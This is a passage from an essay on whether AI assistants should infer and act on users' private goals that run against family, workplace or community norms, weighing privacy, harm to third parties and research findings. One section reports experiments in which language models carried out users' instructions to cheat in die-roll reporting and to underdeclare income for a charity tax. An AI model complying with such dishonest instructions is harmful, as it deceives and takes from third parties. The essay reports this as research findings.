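Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* that observations under varied conditions are more useful than repeated ones. They simulated players of the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Each proposer demanded a weighted average of the share its values favoured and the share it took to be the norm, judging by earlier replies. The researchers gave a second program this formula, so it had to estimate only how much the player preferred wealth to fairness and how much weight it gave to its values rather than the norm.

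After ten rounds, the program found a unique answer in only 57 per cent of cases. In the others, several pairs of numbers fitted equally well. Playing further rounds against the proposer, with replies that tested its limits, raised the figure to 87 per cent but took 8.2 more interactions on average. The program could instead ask what the proposer would demand if an earlier reply had gone the other way, which raised the figure to 84 per cent with only 1.8 questions on average.

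The equivalent question for the wine drinker would be, "What would you order if all your friends were having water?" The answer could show whether the person likes wine or wants to fit in. But a simulated player answers without error or embarrassment, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that such questions may be very demanding for people.

### How well language models infer what people value

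A language model that reads a user's records must also identify which features of her choices matter. Suppose she prefers restaurants with long wine lists because the friends who choose them never comment on what she drinks. An assistant that considered only the wine lists would miss her reason for preferring those restaurants.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this problem. It gives a model a series of choices by an invented user in which a deep value is always paired with a shallow feature. For example, the user might consistently prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model must then predict the user's choice when the features are swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm writes informally. The benchmark's main measure is the share of predictions that follow the value rather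 than the feature.

Across nine models the share was 0.30, and every model was below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Showing models more of the user's choices made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the share to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. When the researchers named the values in a separate check, models matched them to the options accurately, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value lies behind a pattern of choices.

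The earlier choices fit the value and the feature equally well, so a low score here shows which way models lean, not simply how many mistakes they make. Real choices usually offer more clues. Tradition, perhaps the value closest to the wine case, also scored higher than most, at 0.51. The newest model Ashkinaze and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Studies from 2026 used newer models on different tasks and still found weaknesses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 was given a user's request, the system's memories of that user, and two replies. It picked the user's preferred reply 58 per cent of the time. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that models did worse when they had to apply a preference to a new situation where the reason behind it still held.

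Models also apply preferences too widely. *PairPref* (2026) paired situations where a known preference should affect the answer with situations where it shouldn't. Eight models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of the pairs. In one example, the user drank only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. The situation called for choosing from what was available, but a model rejected the coffee there and recommended going to another shop. An assistant could make the same mistake by suggesting wine for the evening a user's parents come to dinner because it has learned that she likes wine.

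The direction of a model's errors matters as much as their number. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had a chatbot talk with 20 people for a month and then predicted their answers to a standard questionnaire about values. The predictions were moderately accurate overall, but they overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. The sample is small, but if the bias is general, assistants will tend to mistake contented members of a community for reluctant ones.

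An assistant should at least recognise when its evidence doesn't settle the matter. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2, people's rankings of single items and asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. When the rankings didn't determine the answer, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Adding an option to say that there wasn't enough information often helped, but in another of the tests Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose that option even when there was enough information to answer.

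### Act, ask or leave the matter alone

Suppose the assistant does have a reasonable estimate. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the private goal and endorses it. Serving that goal is worth 1 to her, a wrong act costs her *C*, and a question costs her *a* in time and awkwardness. If she answers truthfully and the assistant follows her answer, the expected values are:

- Leave the matter alone: 0
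- Ask: *p* − *a*
- Act: *p* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Asking beats doing nothing when *p* exceeds *a*. It costs *a* every time, whereas acting costs *C* only when the assistant is wrong, so acting beats asking when 1 − *p* is below *a*/*C*. With *a* = 0.3, the thresholds are:

| | Leave alone | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong act costs 20 | *p* below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.985 | above 0.985 |
| A wrong act costs 1 | *p* below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |

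*C* might be 20 for delivering a bottle to someone who has struggled with drinking, or to a house where her mother opens the parcels. It might be 1 for a suggestion that she can dismiss and nobody else will see. An assistant that is 80 per cent sure should therefore ask before ordering the bottle, but could suggest one without asking first. *C* covers only harm to the user, so harm to others would have to be added.

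The threshold of 0.985 is very demanding because *p* combines two uncertainties. If the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she wants wine at home, and 80 per cent sure that she would endorse this if she did, *p* is only 0.72. To reach 0.985 it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of both.

Overconfidence can also make the assistant act when it should ask. Suppose it puts *p* at 0.99 in cases where it is right nine times in ten. If *C* is 20, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, while asking is worth 0.6. Hosseini and colleagues' findings make this a realistic worry.

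One wrong guess can also lead to others. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 shopping tasks that GPT-5 had failed. The model typically looked through the user's history for a few turns and then spent the rest of the task searching for products. If it misjudged a preference early, its later searches repeated the error, and it rarely recovered. An assistant that wrongly decided its user wanted wine might add glasses and a corkscrew before she noticed.

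Averages can hide which users the assistant's guesses serve badly. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models users who fall into two groups with opposite tastes, though each user differs from their group on some points. The assistant can ask about some points and has to guess the rest. A user's score is the number of points the assistant guesses correctly.

Suppose there are ten points, 80 per cent of users belong to the larger group, and each person departs from their group on one point in ten. If the assistant asks nothing and assumes everyone has the larger group's tastes, the larger group scores 9 on average and the smaller group scores 1, for an overall average of 7.40. If it asks about one point and uses the answer to guess the user's group, both groups average 7.38. Asking lowers the overall average by 0.02 but raises the smaller group's average from 1 to 7.38.

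Which users the assistant is likely to misjudge depends on where it learned what people usually want. If it learned from the community, it would misjudge a member who likes wine. If it learned from a country where most adults drink, it would misjudge the members who really prefer water. Asking protects these users in both cases.

### Questions that expose and answers that conceal

The calculation treats *a* as small and fixed, which can lead to absurd advice. If one answer will settle the next ten Fridays, serving the goal is worth 10 instead of 1, and asking becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.03. The assistant would then ask nearly everyone in an abstaining community whether they secretly want wine. The question would insult some of them, and it might tempt a woman who is trying to keep a resolution not to drink.

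A question can also reveal the user's private goal to others. Suppose it appears on a family tablet, with a 2 per cent chance that a relative sees it and a harm of 20 if one does. That adds 0.4 to *a*, raising it to 0.7, so asking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.70. The threshold for acting without asking falls to 0.965. But delivery of the bottle can expose her as easily as a question can, so the assistant should usually wait until it can reach her privately.

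The employee in the silent office may be unable to talk to the assistant privately. If her employer supplies the assistant, the employer may keep the logs. If the assistant asked whether she'd like to know what her colleagues earn, the question would suggest to anyone reading the logs that she had been wondering, even if she never replied.

People may also give a respectable answer instead of a true one. Suppose only half of those who want wine at home, and endorse wanting it, will admit it to the assistant. Asking is then worth *p*/2 − 0.3, so it beats doing nothing only when *p* exceeds 0.6. If a wrong act loses only 1, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant does better by showing a dismissible suggestion once *p* exceeds 0.5.

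A denial would also do little to sway a confident assistant. If it began with *p* at 0.9, her "no" would lower the estimate only to 0.82, because half of those who want wine would have said the same. An assistant that treated her answer only as evidence would ask again. But her "no" is also an instruction, which the assistant must follow even if it is still unsure of her tastes.

People may be franker with a machine. Yun and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbot interviewers can reduce the tendency to give socially acceptable answers. An assistant would get this benefit only if the user trusted that nobody else would read the conversation.

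People find it hard to say what they want even when they aren't embarrassed. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of their later choices from their earlier ones and 71 per cent from their written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

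This is good evidence that people's behaviour can be more informative than their descriptions of their tastes. But no community disapproves of choosing the riskier lottery, and most people have no reason to hide or resist such a choice. Writing general instructions is also much harder than answering a question about one bottle.

### The harm in drawing the inference

An assistant could avoid an awkward question by asking a related one and inferring the answer. Park and colleagues describe an assistant that asks whether to begin an email with a greeting to find out whether the user likes polite emails. This is harmless for emails, but if an assistant asked a user about cheese to work out whether she drinks, she would unknowingly reveal something sensitive by answering.

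An assistant can wrong a user by inferring something private about her, even if it never uses the inference. Yun and colleagues cite research by Staab and others which found that language models infer sensitive personal attributes from innocuous text almost as well as people do, at a fraction of the cost, "making such privacy violations at scale possible for the first time". A company that supplies assistants could study every user, which no person would have time to do.

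The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), helps explain what is wrong with this. On her view, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information comes from. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. Privacy therefore doesn't require secrecy. For example, a patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer, about her illness.

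The wine drinker shared her receipts so the assistant could do her shopping, not so it could work out whether she was following her family's rule. The conclusion is also more damaging than the receipts, because it describes her as someone with a secret.

An assistant's conclusion about a user can hurt her even if the assistant doesn't share it. A permanent note that she drinks behind her family's back might leak, reach a court, or influence a suggestion months later while her sister is using the tablet. A number that the assistant computes for one decision and then discards is less worrying. But she can't correct either conclusion if she doesn't know that the assistant has drawn it.

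This privacy harm falls on every user the assistant analyses, including those it never helps. Suppose it examines 1,000 people in abstaining communities and finds 50 who want wine and endorse wanting it. If each of the 50 gains 0.7 after subtracting the burden of being asked a question, the total gain is 35. An average privacy harm of 0.035 across all 1,000 people would cancel that gain, even before counting the burden of questions put to the wrong people. The assistant can avoid most of the privacy harm by waiting to make the estimate until a request calls for it, such as when a user asks it to choose a drink for an evening alone.

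### Menus and permissions

An *open menu* offers every user the same choices, such as a list of drink types shown to every customer who sets up a grocery order. The assistant doesn't need to estimate *p*, and a relative who sees the screen learns nothing specific to this user. In the pay case, an assistant could offer every employee a comparison with published salaries, alongside its help with CVs and performance reviews, but the record of who opened the comparison would still need protection.

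Long menus can make it harder for people to resist something they are trying to avoid. When Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to menus, the impulsive system takes the first option that appeals to it. If each option has a one in ten chance of appealing, the chance of an impulsive choice is 27 per cent with three options and 65 per cent with ten. This is another reason to let a user permanently exclude alcohol from the grocery menu.

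*Permissions* let users decide in advance what the assistant may learn from, what it may bring up and what it may do without checking. A user could let it use her grocery orders but not her restaurant bills, or allow suggestions on her phone but not on the kitchen tablet. *PairPref* found that models tend to apply a user's preferences in every situation, which is a reason to record when each preference applies, such as "wine, when I'm eating alone".

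But users may not know which permissions will serve them best. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether an AI agent should choose for them based on their past choices or their written instructions. Participants picked the better option about as often as they would have by chance. A permissions screen should therefore let users say what they would mind the assistant knowing or doing, rather than have them judge which source of data would make it more accurate. The default settings should also be narrow, because many people will never change them.

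Direct questions are still useful where no standard menu covers the problem, as with the employee whose trips keep falling in his on-call weeks. They are gentler if they don't state what the assistant has inferred. "Would you like drink suggestions for Fridays?" is easier to decline than "You seem to like wine when your family isn't there." If the user asks why the assistant raised the question, it should tell her the real reason and offer to stop reading her restaurant bills.

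## How harm to third parties changes the answer

If the assistant asks the employee on the rota what he wants, it may confirm that he is trying to avoid his on-call weeks. It still won't know whether to help him, because his colleagues would have to cover those weeks and nobody has asked whether they agree to.

### Harm and offence

The usual starting point for such cases is Mill's *harm principle*, which holds that people may exercise power over a member of a civilised community against her will only "to prevent harm to others". Her own good is not a sufficient reason. The principle covers public opinion as well as law, so it limits a disapproving family as much as a court. Her relatives may argue and plead with her, but they may not compel her or make her suffer for refusing.

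The principle is about compulsion, so it applies less directly to an assistant. An assistant that declines to order a bottle doesn't compel the user, who can still walk to the shop. A harm too small to justify forcing someone may still be a good reason not to help them.

Mill also never defines harm in general terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, critics have objected that in an organised society almost anything a person does affects someone else. The wine drinker who has two glasses on Friday might be short with her sister on Saturday. If that counted as harm, the principle would protect very few actions.

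The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm more narrowly, as a setback to a person's interests caused by someone else's wrongful act or omission. Bad luck can also defeat an interest, but Feinberg writes that only human beings can "invade" one. His definition also excludes losses that involve no wrong, such as a tennis player's defeat by a better opponent or a shop's failure when a rival sells something better.

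However, this requirement makes harm depend partly on the community's norms. A colleague who loses a night's sleep has suffered harm in Feinberg's sense only if the employee wronged her by not taking his turn on call, and he wronged her because the team had a rota. If whoever happened to be awake answered the alarms, he could sleep through them without wronging anyone. So an assistant has to know which norms give people claims on one another before it can identify the harms.

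Feinberg treats *offence* separately from harm. It covers disliked states of mind such as disgust, shock and embarrassment. Mill doesn't accept offence as a ground for coercion, but Feinberg does, within limits. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense* lists these limits, which include that the conduct must violate someone's rights, the offence must be serious, and the reaction must be one that people universally dislike. The punishment should be about as heavy as a parking ticket. A niece's drinking at home doesn't meet the first condition, because her aunt has no right to her abstinence.

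*Offense to Others* (Feinberg, 1985) distinguishes minor offence from profound offence, and a devout aunt might still be profoundly offended just by knowing that her niece drinks. That gives the niece a reason to be considerate, but it is a poor reason for her assistant to refuse the order, partly because regulating offensive conduct can make people quicker to take offence, an effect described in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018). Simpson is writing about law, but relatives might well become more easily distressed if they found that their distress controlled what assistants would deliver.

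### Who bears the cost

Breaking a norm can affect other people in several ways, and one act may combine them.

| | Wine at home | Avoiding the rota | Comparing pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to an identifiable person | None, unless someone shares the bill | The colleague who answers Thursday's alarm | A coworker whose salary gets out |
| Small cost spread over many people | Hardly any | A few extra nights for everyone on the team | Some awkwardness in the office |
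| Broken promise | Only if she promised not to drink | He accepted the rota in every meeting | Only if a coworker told her his salary in confidence |
| Offence at knowing about it | Her relatives, if they find out | Resentment, on top of the lost sleep | Coworkers who find the subject vulgar |
| Benefit to people whom the norm disadvantages | Other reluctant members, if they hear of it | Probably none | Coworkers whom the firm underpays |

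Discretion prevents harm to third parties only when the harm depends on someone finding out. The aunt would be distressed only if she learned about the wine, so a discreet delivery spares her. The colleagues on the rota lose sleep whether or not they know why the employee is away. Discretion makes matters worse for them because it stops them from objecting.

This test is harder to apply to promises. If the wine drinker promised her parents that she wouldn't drink, she breaks her word by drinking, even if they never find out. Her parents could release her from the promise, but she can't release herself by deciding, after careful thought, that she no longer agrees with it.

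### The arithmetic of an on-call week

Suppose the employee gets out of one on-call week. This is worth 1 unit of well-being to him, and his five colleagues share the extra nights at a cost of 0.4 each. The total effect is

1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1

The user gains more than any one of his five colleagues loses, so an assistant that compared him with each colleague separately would side with him every time. The colleagues' losses exceed his gain only when they are added together.

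He might think it over, well informed and under no pressure, and wholeheartedly approve of avoiding the rota. Without the guilt, he may enjoy the free week more. But he would have to enjoy it twice as much just to bring the total up to zero, and his colleagues would still lose 0.4 each, because his approval doesn't give them back any sleep.

The colleagues' consent could change the answer. Say that being on call on Thursday is a burden of 3 for the user, because he has his daughter that night, but only 2 for one of his colleagues. Saturday is a burden of 3 for her and 2 for him. If they swap, each of them gains 1 and nobody else's nights change. The assistant can help him propose the swap openly and has no reason to hesitate.

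The colleagues might also cover for him without getting anything back, perhaps because his father is ill. They would still lose sleep, and their loss might still outweigh his gain, but he would not have wronged them, because they chose to help. This holds only if they know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. A junior colleague who tells him "no problem" may be hiding her real preference, just as he hides his in meetings.

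Summing welfare in this way assumes that a unit of the employee's well-being is comparable to a unit of his colleagues', that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and that it doesn't matter who ends up with what. The assistant's figures are also likely to be lopsided, because it has years of the employee's messages and perhaps none of his colleagues'. It therefore has information about his daughter but not about their insomnia. If it put their loss at 0.1 each, the total would be +0.5 and it would help him. The total changes sign at a loss of 0.2 each, and few assistants could estimate precisely enough how much a bad night harms a stranger to tell the two figures apart.

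On a rights-based view, each of the others can insist that the employee take his turns unless they release him, because he agreed to take them and they planned around that. This is true whether the lost sleep harms them by 0.4 or 0.1. Anyone who holds this view has to allow for emergencies, though, since nobody would blame him for missing a night because his daughter was in hospital.

Contractualists can also object to the employee secretly skipping his week, even though they usually compare individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up, and his objection to serving (1) is stronger than any colleague's objection to covering for him (0.4). They ask which general rule people could accept, and he is asking for an exception. Consider a rule that anyone may secretly skip a week when doing so is worth 1 to them. If all six members of the team use it once, each gains 1 from her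 own free week and loses 0.4 in each of the five weeks when someone else is missing. The total is −1 again, but now all the gains and losses fall on the same person over a year. Everyone on the team, including the employee, therefore has a reason to reject the rule that doesn't depend on weighing one person's sleep against another's.

### Counting the aunt's wishes

The colleagues want sleep for themselves, whereas the aunt's preference is about her niece. It isn't obvious that an assistant adding up everyone's welfare should count both preferences.

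On some utilitarian views, an unfulfilled desire about other people's private conduct must count as harm. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that if a religious person wants others to change their private conduct and they don't, both classical and preference utilitarians will regard him as harmed. They disagree about a person who never finds out. Classical utilitarians care about experiences, so for them a delivery the aunt never learns about does her no harm. For a preference utilitarian such as R. M. Hare, it harms her anyway, because her desire goes unfulfilled.

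This has an unwelcome result in a large community. Suppose the bottle is worth 1 to the user, and 200 members would each prefer, by 0.01, that she didn't drink it. The total is 1 − 200 × 0.01 = −1, the same as on the rota, even though the 200 lose nothing except a say in what she drinks at home. With enough neighbours, this kind of sum could rule out almost any unpopular habit.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that preferences about other people's conduct can bring two modest principles into conflict, even if nobody adds up preferences across people. The *Pareto principle* holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is socially better. *Minimal liberalism* holds that at least two people should each have the final say on at least one choice, such as what they read in private. No method of ranking outcomes can satisfy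 both for every possible set of preferences.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more. If Prude decides whether he himself reads it, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd has the same say over his own reading, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Together, these rankings put Lewd reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular.

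In a version of the example with the last bottle of wine instead of the book, the aunt would rather drink the wine herself than let her niece have it, and the niece would rather her aunt drink it, because she would love to see her loosen up. If each woman's assistant respects her private choice, the niece drinks the wine. If the two assistants choose the outcome both women prefer, the aunt drinks it even though she hates it.

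A bargain to reach this outcome would be hard to keep, even though people are free to make one. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) reproduces a passage that presents the case as a bargain, in which the two agree that Prude alone will read the book. But once the niece has given up the bottle, her aunt would rather pour it down the sink, so somebody would have to watch her drink it. An assistant that policed the deal would intrude on the private choice that liberalism is supposed to protect. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the theorem to people who see the same events differently, so the problem doesn't depend on everyone describing the options in the same way.

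One proposal is to leave such preferences out. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished *personal preferences*, about what a person has or does, from *external preferences*, about what other people have or do. He thought a utilitarian count that included external preferences would fail to treat people as equals, because how well someone did would depend partly on how much others approved of her way of life. Robert Goodin, in "Laundering Preferences" (1986), defended filtering out some preferences before making a collective decision.

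Laundering gives sensible results in all of these examples. Without the 200 members' wishes about her drinking, the bottle is worth +1. Without Prude's and Lewd's interest in each other's reading, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and neither has any complaint. Nothing changes in the rota example, because wanting to sleep is a personal preference.

But the filter also removes sincere moral concern. The aunt may have lost a brother to drink and be frightened for her niece. People who campaigned against slavery in countries they never visited were also expressing external preferences, and it seems perverse to class them with a nosy neighbour.

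A defender of laundering can answer that moral concern still matters as a reason, even if it isn't counted as a vote. Slavery was wrong because of what it did to enslaved people, and their personal preferences are grounds for condemning it regardless of how many abolitionists there are. The brother's death is relevant because drinking problems can run in families, which the niece may want to consider. The aunt is free to tell her this, since Mill allowed that kind of persuasion. The answer works less well when nobody's personal preferences are at stake, for example if a community wants to leave an ancient burial ground undisturbed.

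An assistant should also be careful about whose preferences it filters out. If the niece wants her mother to be able to relax at dinner, that is an external preference, and it may be one of the things she cares about most. Dworkin's argument was about what society may count against a person, so it gives the niece's own assistant no reason to ignore her affection for her mother.

### Advising, supplying and carrying out

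Even when a deviation clearly harms someone, an assistant can be involved in it to different degrees. The employee might ask for *advice*, such as whether anyone checks the reasons people give for missing a shift. He might ask the assistant to *supply* something he needs, such as a fake conference invitation. Or he might ask it to *carry out* the whole plan by marking him unavailable in the rota software and sending his excuses.

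The assistant's share of the responsibility depends on how much its help contributes, what it knows, and how much it leaves the user to decide. If it explains how to swap shifts, it gives him information it would give anyone, and he may use it honestly. A forged invitation has hardly any honest use. If the assistant carries out the plan itself, the user may never have to think about the colleague who gets up at three in the morning, and he has no later step at which he might change his mind.

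Unlike a travel agent, an assistant with access to a user's calendar can see that the flight he wants leaves in the middle of his on-call week. It doesn't need to infer why he chose that flight, because his colleagues face the same extra nights whether he is avoiding the rota or has forgotten about it. It can ask "Who is covering Thursday?" before it books, without accusing him of anything. Most of the uncertainty about his private goals doesn't need to be resolved, because third parties are usually affected by the act, whatever the motive.

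Experimental evidence suggests that delegating an act to a machine changes what people are willing to have done. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

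| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, of 801 people, everyone outside the control group could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and a vague instruction lets them profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

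The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may also have thought that a setting labelled "maximize profit" was there for them to use. But changing the labels made little difference, and the main findings held when the researchers measured the reported rolls directly instead of sorting people into categories.

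An assistant that acts on inferred private goals would be vaguer still, because its user wouldn't even have to touch a dial. The employee could keep accepting the rota in meetings and find every few weeks that a trip had come up, without ever asking anyone to get him out of his turn. Köbis and colleagues didn't test such an assistant, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that people would behave worse with it. This suggests that the user should at least have to ask when other people would be harmed.

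In a third study, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for human and machine agents. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked more of it from machines. The agents differed much more in whether they complied. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, although they lost money by disobeying.

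The die-roll task has no obvious victim, so the fourth study added one. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. The models still carried out about 60 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks. In the tax task, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, instructing them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

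Reminding the models that dishonesty violates principles of fairness often failed to stop them from cheating. An explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's message, worked best. For the rota, the equivalent would be a rule against inventing reasons for absence, since general advice to be considerate might achieve little. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The findings about the dial don't depend on these models, because the programs in the first two studies did what participants told them to do.

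Delegation can also make people more considerate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this for a game in which everyone in a group may lose if its members contribute too little. The rota resembles that game in that the employee would also suffer if nobody answered the alarms. But he can be fairly sure that somebody will, so for him missing a single week is more like falsely reporting a six. People also use human agents to avoid responsibility. The same paper cites an experiment by Hamman and others in which participants deciding how much to give away tended to choose agents who would donate the least.

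### When the norm does the harm

In the pay case, the norm itself may harm people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz: "To harm a person is to diminish his prospects". Employees who can't find out that the firm underpays them lose the chance to ask for more or to look for another job. By Feinberg's definition, the firm harms them if it wrongly takes advantage of their ignorance.

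The firm loses money when its employees find out they are underpaid. Suppose it underpays three people by 2,000 a year each. If they compare salaries and get raises, they gain 6,000 a year in total and the firm loses the same amount, so there is no net gain in money. A utilitarian would add that 2,000 probably matters more to an employee than to the firm. Feinberg wouldn't need that step, because the firm has no more claim to its workers' ignorance than a shop has to its customers when a better shop opens.

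The user owes some consideration to a coworker who tells her what he earns, because he might face trouble if his name appeared beside his salary on a list. She would learn nearly as much from pay ranges without names, which her assistant can help her collect.

Serving private goals gives the right result here, but partly by luck. The best-paid person in the office may privately want the silence to continue, and might ask his own assistant to draft a note steering colleagues away from the subject. That assistant would also be serving a private goal. To distinguish the two requests, a defender of serving private goals has to add a condition about harm to others, which was already necessary in the rota case. The argument then supports serving private goals only when nobody else has a legitimate complaint.

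If defenders of norms grant that unjust norms have no authority, the assistant must judge how much harm a norm does before upholding it. In this office, the assistant may see only one employee's salary and a few pay surveys, and a gap between them could reflect her experience or hours. The assistant can help her investigate the gap, but it doesn't have enough evidence to tell her that the firm is cheating her.

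After learning what other firms pay, the user might decide on reflection to keep quiet because she can't risk her job. That settles what she does about her own pay, and her coworkers stay underpaid. They would benefit if she spoke up, but unlike the employee on the rota, who agreed to take his turns, she never agreed to do this for them. The assistant can mention that others may be underpaid too, since a well-informed person would want to know that. If it kept pressing her after that, it would be risking her job to get other people a raise.

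## What happens to a norm when many assistants take the same side

The employee who compares her pay can't change her office's custom alone. If a friend encourages her to ask a coworker what he earns, the advice affects one conversation. But her coworkers may use the same assistant, and so may people in thousands of other offices. Friends also disagree about whether she should ask, so across a community their advice and their mistakes partly cancel out. When one model advises everybody, even a slight leaning for or against norms pushes users the same way in every conversation.

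An extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues shows how this could make communities more alike. Two groups of users have no contact, and their circumstances favour opposite values, +1 and −1. Left alone, each group settles at its own value. But if every assistant's picture of its user settles halfway between the user's values and a neutral set fixed by the developer, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 with the paper's default settings.

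Whether a shared leaning does good or harm depends largely on why people follow the norm.

### Why people keep up a norm they dislike

A norm can have wide public support but very little private support. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how this happens in politics, where people who dislike their government may praise it in public. This is called preference falsification. In his model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs her reputation against her integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow as more people join it. But the further her professed view is from her real one, the greater the strain on her. She ignores the effect of her choice on who governs, because one person's choice hardly ever changes that.

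The same reasoning applies at a dinner table. Suppose the strain of pretending to approve of the rule against wine is as bad for the user's cousin as losing 4.5 units of goodwill. She would lose 5 units if she were the first to speak against the rule, and 1 less for each relative who had already done so. If no one else has spoken, she keeps quiet. Once one relative has, she would lose only 4 units, so she speaks too, though her opinion of the rule hasn't changed.

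Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He argues that when people hide their opposition, a government looks much safer than it is. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Khomeini, who led the movement against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it.

Hidden opposition can produce *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. Ross and Wang (2025) argue in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* that researchers have paid too little attention to how this differs from preference falsification, in which people conceal what they think. Either can occur without the other. A dictator's subjects may know that their neighbours hate him too, and still cheer because the police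 are watching. A student who overestimates how much her classmates drink may drink more than she would like in order to be normal, even if nobody would punish her for drinking less.

The difference determines whether an assistant can help by giving people information. The student may drink less if she learns how much her classmates really drink. The dictator's subjects already know what their neighbours think, and telling them would not remove the threat from the police.

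### What Saudi men believed about one another

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether correcting such a mistake changes what people do. They recruited 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35 and with at least some college education, and ran sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. Each man answered anonymously on a phone whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a gift card for the most accurate guess.

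In all, 87 per cent agreed. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed half the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their session. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Among those who hadn't seen the figure, 23 per cent chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of those who had. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, as pluralistic ignorance would predict, although the difference between them and the other men wasn't statistically significant.

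Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. They could use answers from 381 of them.

| What the husband reported | Had not seen the figure | Had seen the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
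| His average guess at support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. All of them are based on husbands' reports, and data are missing for about a quarter of the original men, though Bursztyn and colleagues found no sign that this distorted the comparison.

A second experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or, for 20 per cent more pay, interviewing people in shopping malls. Of the women who received no information, 18 per cent chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who learned that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

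*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students in Riyadh the same questions and largely confirmed that people underestimate this support. The answers to its questions about how women's work affects the family showed markedly different patterns. So an assistant shouldn't assume that people who misjudge each other's views on one question also misjudge them on every related question.

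In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives had only small misperceptions, while those who rarely discussed it had very large ones. This is a correlation, but it suggests a problem with discreet help, which gives people no occasion to talk.

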